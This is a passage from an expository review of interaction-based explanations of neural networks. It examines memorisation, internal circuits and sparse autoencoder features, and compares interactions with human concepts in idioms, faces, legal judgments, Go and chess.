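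The cancellation criterion would also fail. The totals in the table add up to zero, the correct score for six digits, so the effects cancel completely and would look like noise by the pruning study's standard. But a network that kept only orders one to three would score this input as 6 − 30 + 80 = 56.

Parity also shows that simple interactions aren't always useful early approximations. For two variables, single effects could approximate part of an AND. For this parity rule, seeing any five of the six digits leaves the answer as uncertain as a coin toss, so a network gains nothing from learning part of the rule. The parity network in the 2023 sparsity paper doesn't establish how such rules generalise. Only 1,024 sequences of ten binary digits exist, so the network could have fitted its 1,000 training sequences by memorising them.

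In 2022, Power and colleagues at OpenAI used the name "grokking" for what happened when small networks fitted all their training examples early and began to generalise only much later. Their tasks included addition modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. In the usual account of training phases, networks learn generalisable interactions first and overfit last, but these networks memorised the answers first. A wide gap between training and test performance therefore doesn't always mean that further training is useless.

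In this case, we can't detect the change from the order of the interaction, which is two both before and after the network learns the rule. The input has two variables, the numbers to be added, and neither determines the answer alone. A network needs both numbers whether it has memorised the answer to 41 + 78 or learned to add.

Comparing the network with a second one could show whether an interaction reflects a general rule or a memorised detail. If two networks have each memorised a different half of the sums, the pair 41 and 78 will have a strong effect in the network trained on that sum and probably not in the other. Once both have learned to add, the pair should have a similar effect in both. The second network also has to be past the late jump, or the test will wrongly classify a general rule as a memorised detail.

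### When high order points to memorisation

The most direct evidence linking high-order interactions to memorisation comes from networks trained on wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of image network with 0% to 30% of the labels wrong, and more wrong labels led to stronger high-order interactions. No rule about the images predicts a random wrong label, so the network has to use details that single out each mislabelled image. High-order interactions are therefore a plausible warning sign of memorisation when small combinations of inputs can solve most of a task, as in sorting photographs or judging reviews, and when these interactions grow while performance on new data has stopped improving.

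High order is weak evidence that any single interaction is memorised. An AND of many variables may be part of a real rule, as in parity, or a side effect of fitting other inputs, as in the growth on unseen images. To tell these apart for a particular network, one could train more networks, some on the same data and some on different data. An interaction that recurs only among networks trained on the same data probably reflects something particular to those examples. One that recurs in neither group more likely comes from random starting parameters or noise. If an interaction recurs in both groups, its order is no reason to call it memorised.

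## Do interactions show what happens inside the network?

Researchers often say that a network "encodes" an interaction. This can mean that the network's score depends on a combination of inputs, as it does when "never" and "fails" together raise it. It can also mean that some internal state represents the combination, such as a unit that becomes active when both words are present and affects later layers. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) uses the first meaning, defining a network as encoding an AND relationship when the AND effect is nonzero. Interaction effects are computed only from inputs and scores, so showing that an internal state represents a combination requires other evidence.

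### Two circuits with the same interactions

The dividend formula uses only the scores v(T), so two networks that give the same score for every masked version of an input have the same dividends, even if their layers and parameters differ. The same is true of Fourier coefficients and the other indices.

Two small circuits show how different the insides can be. Each has two input variables, equal to 1 when unmasked and 0 when masked, and one hidden unit h:

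Circuit A: h = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and v = h
Circuit B: h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), and v = x₁ + x₂ − 1 + h

| Variables left unmasked | Hidden unit, A | Hidden unit, B | Score, both circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both circuits have an interaction of 1 for the pair and no other effects. The hidden unit in circuit A detects the pair. The hidden unit in circuit B is active only when both variables are masked, so it is inactive on the original input.

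Some nonlinear step must combine the two variables, because a network that only added their separate contributions to the score couldn't produce an interaction. But that step can come as late as the conversion to log odds. Suppose a network chooses between "dog", "cat" and "fox" for a photograph of a dog. One patch adds 3 to the raw output for "cat", another adds 3 to the raw output for "fox", and all raw outputs are otherwise 0. The log odds of "dog" are −0.69 with both patches masked, −3.05 with either one present and −3.69 with both. The interaction is about 1.7, although each patch affects a different raw output and only the final conversion combines them.

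A network can also represent a phrase internally when the interaction between its words is zero. This happens, for example, if a unit detects "never fails" but no later layer uses the unit's output.

### Are interactions more fundamental than neurons?

Zhang and colleagues accept that interactions don't point to particular neurons, and see this as an advantage. They contrast their work with mechanistic interpretability, which studies what individual neurons and groups of components do, and say that interactions are "encoded by the entire ANN" (artificial neural network). They suggest that interactions may be more fundamental than neurons because they transfer between inputs and between models in a way that individual neurons don't.

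Another reason to prefer interactions, according to Cheng and colleagues, is that they always refer to words or patches that a person can look at. In a fully connected network, a unit in a middle layer can draw on the whole input, so a reader learns little from its importance to the score.

The argument from transfer is weaker because the comparison is uneven. Two networks that read the same sentence share the input words "never" and "fails", but their neurons have no shared names. Shuffling the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes their numbering but not the network's outputs. A fair comparison would first match neurons by their behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues give no figures for matched neurons.

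Interactions should also transfer between any two networks with similar scores, whatever their neurons do. Interactions may therefore be more fundamental in the way that a program's specification is more fundamental than its code, since many different programs can meet one specification. But someone who wants to find and repair a faulty step needs the code.

In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues more cautiously describe their method as projecting a network's inference patterns onto the space of interactions, and say that the result isn't fully equivalent to the function the network computes. Lou and colleagues likewise call interactions a "compact functional approximation" of a language model's prediction. Both descriptions are about the function a network computes, and they are easier to defend than a claim about its internal states.

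### What the causal graph describes

Ren and colleagues arrange interactions in a three-level graph that they call a causal graph. The bottom level has a node for each input variable, showing whether that variable is masked. The middle level has a node for each interaction, which switches on when all the interaction's variables are unmasked. The top node adds up the effects of the middle nodes that are on.

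The graph looks like a small neural network, but Ren and colleagues say that it concerns causality between the network's input and output, not true causes hidden in the data. The bottom nodes correspond to masking variables, which an analyst can do, and a graph with all the interactions predicts the result of every combination of masks. This is a causal claim in the ordinary sense, because the analyst intervenes on the input and the score changes as predicted.

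The middle nodes have no such guarantee. The two circuits have the same causal graph, with a single middle node whose effect is 1. If that node stood for the hidden unit, switching the unit off while both variables are present would lower the score from 1 to 0. This happens in circuit A, but in circuit B the unit is already at 0 when both variables are present, so switching it off changes nothing.

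Ren and colleagues also simplify the graph by giving a separate node to any group of variables that several interactions share. These nodes add levels between the input and the output, but the levels only shorten the description and need not match the network's layers.

### Interactions in successive layers

Cheng and colleagues looked for interactions inside networks. A middle layer produces many numbers, called features, but no single score to analyse. For each layer, the researchers therefore trained a linear classifier to do the network's own task from that layer's features, without changing the network. They used the classifier's log odds as the layer's score and extracted AND and OR interactions from it in the usual way.

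They applied this to a seven-layer fully connected network, VGG-11 and ResNet-20 on the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, and to two sizes of BERT on film reviews. At the final layer, the image networks had about 22 salient interactions per MNIST image and 46 per CIFAR-10 image.

The researchers then compared each layer with the final one. If a pair of variables has an effect of 3 in a middle layer and 2 in the final layer, they count 2 as shared and 1 as later forgotten. If the signs differ, nothing is shared. From these amounts they calculated two ratios for each order of interaction:

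completeness = shared strength / total strength in the final layer
redundancy = forgotten strength / total strength in the middle layer

In the example, completeness is 1 and redundancy is one third. Completeness started to rise in early layers for most orders, but it stayed low for high-order interactions even in late layers. Redundancy usually rose and then fell. Cheng and colleagues conclude that early and middle layers build most of the interactions the network finally uses and many that it doesn't use, and that later layers mainly remove the unused ones. In ResNet-20, the later layers usually discarded high-order interactions without adding new ones.

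This method can reveal something that the final score can't. With two labels, as in the film reviews, the log odds of a linear classifier are a weighted sum of the layer's features plus a constant. By the linearity axiom, an AND effect in that score is the same weighted sum of the AND effects in the individual features. If it isn't zero, at least one feature in the layer must respond to the variables jointly. (This holds exactly before the researchers remove noise and split the score into AND and OR parts. With ten labels, as in the standard versions of the image datasets, the conversion to log odds can also create interactions.)

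The results don't show that the network uses what the classifier finds, because the classifier isn't part of the network and may combine features that no later layer combines. Cheng and colleagues reply that this mismatch is central to their research, because middle layers contain redundant features that later layers drop. But an interaction that they count as forgotten may be one that the network dropped or one that only the classifier put together. A "new" interaction in a later layer may also have been present earlier, in features to which the classifier gave little weight.

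The classifier also wouldn't distinguish the two circuits. In circuit B, a linear classifier that received x₁, x₂ and the hidden unit could add them and subtract 1, which gives the same interaction as in circuit A.

### Interactions between attention heads

Another approach is to treat parts of the network as the variables. Butler and colleagues did this with attention heads, the components of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. They studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They ran separate experiments on layers 1 to 3, 14 to 16 and 30 to 32, so each experiment had 96 variables. They masked a head by setting its output to zero.

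The score was the model's accuracy on 120 multiple-choice questions about US history. For each group of layers, the researchers measured this accuracy for 5,000 random subsets of heads, which took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. They used the results to fit ProxySPEX and a model that gives each head a separate effect, then used each fit to choose which heads to keep. A third method kept the best of 5,000 random subsets of the required size.

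They then tested the pruned models on the remaining 111 questions. The heads chosen with ProxySPEX gave the highest accuracy in all three groups of layers, at each of the three pruning levels tested. This suggests that interactions between heads help predict which heads the model can do without. But the test was small, so at an accuracy of 60% the standard error is almost 5 percentage points.

Interactions, especially those between heads in the same layer, also made up a larger share of the variation in accuracy in deeper layers. The set-up creates some of these interactions, because when the researchers removed heads from a layer, they scaled up the outputs of the remaining heads to compensate. If a layer had two heads with outputs a and b, keeping both would give a + b, but keeping only one would give 2a or 2b. The heads would interact even if their original outputs simply added up. The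 scaling applied to all three groups, so it doesn't by itself explain why the share grew with depth.

Interactions between attention heads, unlike those between words, involve parts of the network itself. They show only that accuracy depends on certain heads jointly, not what the heads compute or which words they respond to. Butler and colleagues similarly describe ProxySPEX as a way to find which combinations of inputs matter, before researchers use other methods to investigate how the model computes with them.

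### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

Much work on the inside of language models now uses sparse autoencoders, which are second, smaller networks that learn to rebuild a layer's activations (the numbers the layer produces) from a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at a time. A circuit is a set of internal components that together account for some behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) builds circuits from sparse autoencoder features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Each example had between about 10,700 and 31,100 candidate features with a nonzero attribution, while most studies of input interactions use ten or so variables.

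Some of these features correspond to combinations of words. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that sparse autoencoders become organised around the most common short sequences of words or word pieces in the input. *PolySAE* (2026) describes an autoencoder that can also multiply features together, and a product of features for "coffee" and "star" matched contexts about Starbucks. The strength of such products didn't just reflect how often the two features occurred together. These products are close to Li and Zhang's "green hand" example, but they help to rebuild activations, and a product can do that without affecting a particular score.

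*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that a feature may change which positions an attention head reads from, yet have no recognisable connection to any word in the input or output. A list of input interactions could include such a feature's effect but would not show that the feature exists.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) apply the mathematics of interactions to the features themselves. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and one position, and removed different subsets of them while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They ran the model on 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, using 256 to fit the effects and the other 128 to test the predictions. The study covered three language models and six behaviours, such as copying a word or making a verb agree with its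 subject.

Separate effects were usually enough to rank the subsets well. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.978 with separate effects alone and 0.996 with pairs included. Pairs mattered more when the researchers added 16 published features to steer a Llama model's answers to 1,400 questions. In that test, separate effects left 64% of the variance unexplained, and including pairs reduced this to 39%.

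In their most informative experiment, Ma and colleagues tested whether the features are good units. They mixed each prompt's 16 contributions into 16 new ones that spanned the same part of the activation and had the same total. The model stayed the same, so only the choice of units changed. The original features interacted less than the mixed ones in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, separate effects left 2% of the variance unexplained with the original features, compared with 12% with the mixed ones. The amount of interaction inside a network depends on the units the analyst picks, just as it does for words and phrases, but here the comparison gives a reason to prefer the original features.

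### Testing both levels together

Cheng and colleagues start from words and patches but don't alter the layers they study, whereas Ma and colleagues alter internal features without tracing the interactions back to words. A joint test would alter internal features and trace the interactions back to the words or patches of the same input.

For "never fails", the analyst would run the network on the four masked versions of the sentence and record the score and every feature in a chosen layer. The four-term formula gives an interaction for each feature. Suppose one feature is 0 with neither word, 0.2 with "never", 0.1 with "fails" and 5 with both. If it responded to the words separately, its value with both would be 0.2 + 0.1 − 0 = 0.3. The analyst would run the full sentence again with this feature changed from 5 to 0.3 and the rest of the layer unchanged. With the partly invented scores used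 earlier, the score should fall from 0.98 to −2.16 if the feature carries the whole interaction. If the score barely changes, other features carry the interaction or the network combines the two words in a later layer.

This test identifies the hidden unit in both circuits. It changes the unit from 1 to 0 in circuit A and from 0 to −1 in circuit B, and the score falls from 1 to 0 in both. But the unit in circuit B can never reach −1 by itself, and putting a real network into an impossible state could change the score for unrelated reasons. The analyst would therefore need to make changes of the same size to features that don't respond to the words jointly, and check that the other interactions in the sentence stay the same.

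The test would be most useful on two networks that share an interaction. If changing one feature in each network removed the interaction, the analyst could compare when the two features are active. The features might behave alike, or they might differ as much as the hidden units in circuits A and B. If they differed that much, the networks would produce the same interaction through different mechanisms.

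## Do the interactions correspond to categories that people use?

If the joint test succeeded and one internal feature carried the whole interaction between "never" and "fails", we would know where the network combines the two words. We would still need a further argument to call a salient interaction like this one a concept, because the test wouldn't show that the network has a concept of praise or any other category that a person would recognise.

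### From recurring interactions to concepts

Li and Zhang come closest to giving one. They list four properties that interactions should have if a network really learns concepts. Turned into an argument that it does, with recurrence across inputs and across networks combined, their list becomes:

1. **Few.** A small number of interactions account for the network's scores on an input.
2. **Recurring.** The same interactions appear in other inputs of the same category and in other networks trained for the task.
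3. **Consistent.** Each interaction usually pushes the score in the same direction.
4. **Sufficient.** Interactions that are few, recurring and consistent are concepts.
5. **Conclusion.** The salient interactions are concepts that the network has learned.

Experiments give partial support to Few, Recurring and Consistent, at least for small inputs whose variables correspond. Li and Zhang don't defend Sufficient, the premise needed to infer a concept from a pattern in the scores. They argue instead that if a network learns concepts, its interactions should be few, recurring and consistent. Failing these tests would be evidence against the claim that a network learns concepts, but a network could pass them without learning any. In their abstract, Li and Zhang say only that the results are "partially aligned with human intuition".

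When Ren and colleagues published their proof of sparsity, they linked interactions to concepts by definition. They call the definition of a concept an open problem that involves cognitive science, neuroscience and mathematics, and they set the cognitive part aside. Instead, they define interactions as "faithful inference patterns (or concepts)" if the interactions are sparse, match the scores of all masked inputs, and recur across inputs of the same category.

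Researchers can define a technical term as they like, and this definition makes Sufficient true, but the conclusion then means only that the interactions have the three properties. It is not a reason to expect anything else that people associate with the word "concept". For example, someone with the concept of a beginner can recognise one from a description that uses none of the familiar words, but the definition doesn't require a network to be able to do this.

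In June 2026, Lou and colleagues added a requirement that does refer to people. They write that an ideal pattern should be "semantically interpretable", and they offer examples from language models as evidence that interactions usually are. In one example, "strong" and "spatial" together add 0.87 to the score for "variation" as the next word, which makes an ordinary phrase. In another, "virtually" and "virginia" add 0.19 to the score for "min", a combination with no obvious meaning. Zhang and colleagues were more cautious two months later. They say that one can roughly interpret interactions as phrases that the network has learned, but that these phrases "may differ from human intuition".

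Interactions differ from human concepts mainly in being less general. A person who knows what a beginner is can apply the idea to beginners they have never met, and can recognize it wherever it appears in a sentence and however the speaker phrases it. An interaction is a set of variables in one input, so it can recur in another input only if someone has matched the variables of the two inputs.

### An idiom, a face and the sky

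Li and Zhang's "green hand" example seems to give the strongest support for treating interactions as concepts. Suppose a network scores how likely a sentence is to be about a beginner, and "green" and "hand" have a strong joint effect in "he is a green hand". Words can be matched by spelling instead of position, so an analyst can easily look for the same pair in "the green hand dropped the tray". The analyst should also try "her green hand left a print on the wall", where the pair should have no joint effect on this score. A network that showed the effect in the second sentence but not the third would treat "green hand" as a unit only when it is an idiom.

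Different wordings of the same concept can produce different interactions. "Green hand" means a beginner and can produce an interaction between "green" and "hand". "Novice" is a single word, so it has a first-order effect, and "new to the job" might have a second-order effect for "new" and "job". A list of interactions would contain three entries of different orders and sizes, and the formula doesn't indicate that all three concern beginners. The interaction between "green" and "hand" is therefore evidence that the network encodes that expression, which requires less than encoding the concept of a beginner.

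Independent evidence suggests that language models treat idioms partly as units. In *Knowing Your Nonlinearities*, Singhvi, Erkelens and colleagues (2024) measured interactions with the Shapley-Taylor index and found that they were stronger within idiomatic expressions. English speakers would also say that the words of an idiom belong together, so here the interactions match a category people use, "idiom". However, the measurements don't show whether the model connects an idiom to other phrases with the same meaning.

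Faces raise a different difficulty. Li and Zhang describe the eyes, nose and mouth as forming a "face" concept, which is active only when all three are visible. People aren't so strict, and most of us recognise a face behind a surgical mask. Suppose a network is equally tolerant, and its score is 1 when at least two of the three parts are visible and 0 otherwise. Its AND effects are:

| Parts | Effect |
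|---|---|
| Each part alone | 0 |
| Each pair | 1 |
| All three | −2 |

The effects of the three pairs add up to 3 when the whole face is visible, but the score is only 1, so the joint effect of all three parts must be −2. A reader looking for the "face" concept in this list would find that the joint effect of eyes, nose and mouth counts against a face. Allowing OR effects doesn't help, because the smallest possible total absolute effect is still 5, and no list that reaches it gives all three parts a positive joint effect. Human categories often tolerate missing parts, and a simple rule that allows for them can look complicated and even backwards when written as interactions.

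Masking also doesn't test whether the arrangement of the parts matters, because the eyes, nose and mouth are in their normal places whenever all three are unmasked. A network that required the parts to be in the right arrangement would have the same interactions on ordinary photographs as one that responded to them in any arrangement. Running both networks on pictures with the nose moved to the forehead would distinguish them. Also, the real face networks, Li and Zhang's and the one in the 2026 study, learned to detect whether a person was wearing glasses, a task that hardly requires a concept of a face.

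A third case is the sky, which a person would say can be anywhere in the picture. The sky detector from the discussion of sparsity gives a score of 1 if any unmasked patch is blue. In one photograph the sky covers patches 1, 2 and 3, and in another it covers patches 3, 4 and 5. If the score is written with ORs, each photograph has one interaction, and the two differ because they involve different sets of patches. If it is written with ANDs, each photograph has seven effects, and the only one they share is the effect of patch 3 alone. A dictionary of frequent interactions would cover few of these, although the network applies the same rule to both photographs.

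If an annotator outlined the sky in every photograph and treated it as one variable, the same network would have a single first-order effect called "sky", and it would recur perfectly. Its generality across positions would come from the annotator's outlines. The name would still overstate what the network detects, because this network scores a blue wall 1 and a sunset 0.

A network's rule can therefore apply everywhere without any recurring interaction, and an interaction can recur because a person matched the variables.

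### Agreement with annotators and experts

A more direct approach is to ask people what matters in an input and compare their answers with the interactions. Kang and colleagues did this with SPEX and the questions about encyclopedia articles, which come from a dataset called HotpotQA. Annotators had marked the sentences needed for each answer, and each sentence was one variable. The researchers scored the ten strongest interactions by

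recovery = average over the ten interactions of (marked sentences in the interaction / all sentences in the interaction)

An interaction between two marked sentences and one unmarked sentence contributes 2/3. SPEX had a higher recovery rate than two related, established indices, Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf, for every number of model calls tested. All three methods could find interactions up to at least order three, which was enough because no question needed more than three sentences.

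A perfect recovery rate is impossible here. Three marked sentences form only seven different sets, so at least three of the ten interactions must include an unmarked sentence. For interactions of up to three sentences, the highest possible rate is 0.9 with three marked sentences and about 0.77 with two. In a text of 128 sentences, three of them marked, a randomly chosen set would score about 0.02 on average. A list of ten single sentences could reach 0.3 at most, so a rate well above that requires joint effects, not just a good ranking of sentences.

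The researchers also show one text of 128 sentences in which the strongest third-order interaction is between exactly the three marked sentences. That text has 341,376 possible sets of three sentences, so luck does not plausibly explain the match.

The comparison is well designed because the annotators marked the sentences for another purpose and couldn't have been influenced by SPEX. It supports the view that the model answers from the same evidence a person would use. But any reader, human or not, has to combine those sentences to answer such a question from the text. The interaction shows where the evidence is for one question but doesn't apply to the next, which comes with different articles, so in that respect it isn't much like a concept.

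Agreement was much worse in law. *Evaluating the Correctness of Inference Patterns Used by LLMs for Judgment* (2024), another paper from Zhang's group, examines two general language models and two trained on legal texts. The researchers used English and Chinese legal datasets, with 100 cases for each task. Two lawyers with over ten years of experience picked ten informative phrases from each case. A group of 16 legal experts and volunteers then labelled each phrase as relevant to the judgment, irrelevant to it, or forbidden, which usually meant it described somebody else's actions.

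Using these labels, the researchers counted an AND interaction as reliable if it contained at least one relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. They divided each OR interaction's effect equally among its phrases and counted the part that went to relevant phrases as reliable. The reliable share, which is the total size of the reliable effects divided by the total size of all salient effects, was generally below half. The paper concludes that over half of the interactions represent unreasonable or incorrect grounds for judgments, even when the judgments are correct.

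In the paper's main example, Andy chases and bites Charlie, and Bob then hits Charlie with a shovel and kills him. The legal model SaulLM correctly judged that Andy had committed assault. These are five of its single-phrase AND effects on the score for that judgment:

| Phrase | Experts' label | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| "slightly injured" | Relevant | 0.47 |
| "bit" | Relevant | 0.33 |
| "with a shovel" | Forbidden | 0.93 |
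| "injuring" | Forbidden | 0.19 |
| "death" | Forbidden | −1.04 |

The reliable share was 41.5% for SaulLM and 44.5% for BAI-Law, a model trained on Chinese law. Bob's shovel has a stronger effect on SaulLM's judgment of Andy than Andy's own bite does, which certainly looks like a flaw.

But the share should be compared with what chance would produce. In this case the experts labelled four phrases relevant, two irrelevant and four forbidden. If a model's interactions were unrelated to these labels, 40% of single-phrase effects would count as reliable, as would an average of 40% of OR effects, 31% of pairs joined by AND and 17% of triples joined by AND. Since the models mostly used low-order interactions, the expected share would be somewhat below 40%. The measured shares are a little above that, so on this evidence the models were only slightly better than chance at separating relevant phrases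 from forbidden ones.

The sorting rule can also label correct reasoning as unreliable. For example, a model might lower the score for assault by 1 because of "death", since a death suggests a more serious charge. It might then raise the score by 1 because of "hit", "with a shovel" and "death" together, since they make it clear that Bob was responsible. In the full text the two effects cancel, so Bob's crime correctly has no effect on the judgment of Andy, but the rule would still count both effects as unreliable. Something like this may have happened with SaulLM, since the three forbidden effects in the table add up to just 0.08. The effect of "death" by itself is measured with the other nine phrases masked, and a lawyer reading that version of the case might not know whom to blame either.

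An experiment with changed wording gives better evidence, because its result doesn't depend on how anyone sorts interactions. In a robbery case, SaulLM's judgment was "Robbery" when the victim was a judge, a lawyer or a policeman. It changed to "Not mentioned" when the victim was a volunteer or a programmer, although the victim's job shouldn't affect the judgment.

In the same example, changing the victim's job from judge to volunteer reduced the combined effect of the job, "a day's work" and "belongings" from 0.22 to 0.06. The researchers cite this as a sign of bias, but their rule counts the effect as reliable because it contains a relevant phrase and no forbidden ones. They could have avoided both problems by asking the experts, who labelled only individual phrases, whether particular combinations were good grounds for a judgment.

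### Readable names come with the variables

Many published interactions are easy to read. For example, the light, front wheel and middle of the frame of a motorbike seem a plausible combination for a network to detect. But people had named those parts before anyone calculated an interaction. The ShapeNet dataset labels a motorbike's gas tank, seat, handle, light, wheels and frame, and the researchers divided the wheels and frame further to get nine parts. All 511 non-empty sets of these parts therefore have readable names, even sets chosen at random.

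Each motorbike in Li and Zhang's experiments is a cloud of 2,500 points. If each point were a variable, there would be more than three million pairs, and hardly any would have a name. The network might respond to a small region where the seat meets the frame, but in an analysis with nine named parts, this could only appear as an effect of the seat, the frame or both.

The choice of words similarly affects the results for language models. Zhang and colleagues picked meaningful phrases by hand, while Lou and colleagues chose ten words at random from those they considered meaningful in each prompt. In the legal study, lawyers chose the phrases. Interactions between words chosen this way will look meaningful however the network uses them, because the words themselves are meaningful. Words such as "of" and "which" were never removed from the input, although they could have produced the interactions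 that are hardest to interpret.

The 2026 study used the unlabelled blocks of a grid to count interactions in photographs, but it used annotated faces and motorbikes to measure recurrence across inputs. This choice is understandable because the same square of a grid may contain a tail in one photograph and grass in the next. The best evidence for recurrence therefore comes from variables that people had already named.

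Results from unlabelled variables are more informative. Kang and colleagues asked a vision-language model what was in a photograph, and its output was "A dog playing with a basketball." The variables were the cells of a grid, so nobody had outlined the dog or the ball beforehand. SPEX found positive interactions between cells with the dog and cells with the ball, and negative interactions between different parts of the dog, as one would expect if those parts repeat the same information. In this one photograph, the interactions follow the objects, although a person still has to recognise that the cells show a dog.

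Singhvi and colleagues found that interactions in image classifiers reflect the boundaries of objects. In language models, they related interactions to syntactic distance, which is how far apart two words are in the grammatical structure of a sentence. In "the keys to the cabinet are missing", for example, "keys" is grammatically close to "are", although three words separate them. Interactions varied more with syntactic distance in models that fill in missing words than in models that predict the next word.

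The results for speech models fit a principle from phonetics that the openness of the mouth affects how much a speech sound changes with the sounds around it. Few speakers know this principle, so it is hardly a category they use. But linguists found it by studying speech, not neural networks, so the agreement can't come from researchers choosing convenient names.

These findings are good evidence that, on average, the strength of interactions follows structure that people have independently described in images and language. This supports a connection between interactions and human categories, but not the stronger idea that each salient interaction is a category. For example, pairs of pixels within an object could interact more strongly on average than pairs across its edge, even if no single interaction corresponded to an object.

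A simple control would show how much of the readability comes from the network. The analyst could divide each face into nine arbitrary regions of the same sizes as the named parts and compare the lists of interactions. If the named parts regularly gave shorter lists, the network's scores would match the boundaries that people draw. Ma and colleagues made a similar comparison inside language models. They mixed the features of an autoencoder and found that the original features interacted less than the mixed ones.

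The analyst could also show readers two lists of word combinations, one from the network and one drawn at random from the same words, with the same number of words in each combination. If readers couldn't tell the lists apart, any meaning they saw in the network's list would come from the words themselves rather than from how the network combined them. If they could, they would have noticed something about the network's choice of combinations, and researchers could then investigate what it was.

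### Patterns that people don't recognise

A pattern that nobody recognises isn't necessarily a mistake. Computer programs beat the best human players at Go and chess, so they presumably encode some knowledge that the players lack. If that knowledge includes useful concepts, we should expect a mismatch with human categories, and the interesting question is whether people can learn the concepts.

*Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) aimed to teach players in this way. It analysed the value network of KataGo, an open-source program that has defeated top players. This network estimates who is winning, and the score was the log odds of a win for White. The variables were ten stones, five of each colour, and the other stones stayed in place.

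Go avoids some of the usual problems with masking because removing a stone leaves an empty point, which is normal on a board. But masking can also leave far more stones of one colour than the other, which is rare in real games. The network's estimate levelled off on such boards, which produced many high-order interactions. The researchers reduced these by fitting a correction for the difference in stone counts, and they proposed an extra penalty on sets of six or more stones. Even so, a single board usually had about 100 to 250 interactions, which they considered too many to teach.

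They therefore looked for groups of stones that were common to several interactions, called them coalitions, and chose 50 with the guidance of professional players. The value of a coalition T is

φ(T) = sum over all S ⊇ T of (|T| / |S|) · (I_and(S) + I_or(S))

so a coalition of three stones gets the whole of its own effect and three-quarters of the effect of any set of four that contains it.

The paper shows 16 coalitions from four games and discusses 13 of them. Nine appear in comparisons that made sense to the players. In one game, for example, adding a particular white stone to a group of three stones lowered the group's value, and the players agreed that this stone was a poor move. The other four appear in comparisons that conflicted with the players' understanding. On one board, stones 6, 7 and 8 had a value of 1.00, in White's favour, while stones 3, 6 and 7 had a value of −1.15, and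 the difference confused the players.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the formula can give a coalition a lower value when a helpful stone is added. Suppose stones 2, 3 and 8 have a joint effect of 1, stone 1 adds 5 by itself, and there are no other effects. The coalition of stones 2, 3 and 8 is worth 1. Adding stone 1 lowers the value to 0, because no interaction contains all four stones. By the paper's reasoning, stone 1 is a poor move, even though it contributes more than any other stone on the board.

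The players also helped to choose the coalitions, saw the results before explaining them, and co-wrote the paper. Experts can usually find something to say about a position, and it is hard to know how often they would have explained the opposite result too. A blind test would show them two coalitions and ask which one the network valued more. The study supports the modest claim that players can explain some of the values in Go terms. It didn't measure whether anybody played better afterwards.

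Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested whether people can learn a network's concepts. They extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that mastered the game by playing against itself, and illustrated each concept with typical positions. Four top grandmasters got better at solving these positions. The researchers conclude that AlphaZero may have knowledge that human players lack but can learn.

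Improvement after teaching is a better sign of a concept than recognition, because the concept doesn't need to have a name already. It is also closer to what we mean by "concept", since the learner has to apply an idea to a position and not just agree with a description of it. With only four players, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. Schut and colleagues also extracted the concepts with their own new method. Their result makes it more plausible that networks have useful concepts people lack, but it doesn't show that salient interactions are those concepts.

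Without a test of this kind, the claim that a network has learned something new is too easy to defend, because researchers can count patterns that players recognise as evidence that the method works and patterns that confuse them as discoveries. In Go, Zhang's group treated patterns that conflict with human understanding as possible new insights, but in law it treated them as flaws in the model.

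Both readings may be right, because KataGo plays better than any human, while nobody claims that SaulLM judges better than the lawyers who labelled its cases. But this reason rests on what we know about the two systems' performance, not on the interactions. To decide which reading fits a single pattern, one has to test that pattern. For the confusing stones on the Go board, KataGo could play out many games from positions with and without the pattern, and players who had studied it could try to evaluate positions they hadn't seen. In law, an analyst can change the victim's job and see whether the verdict changes.
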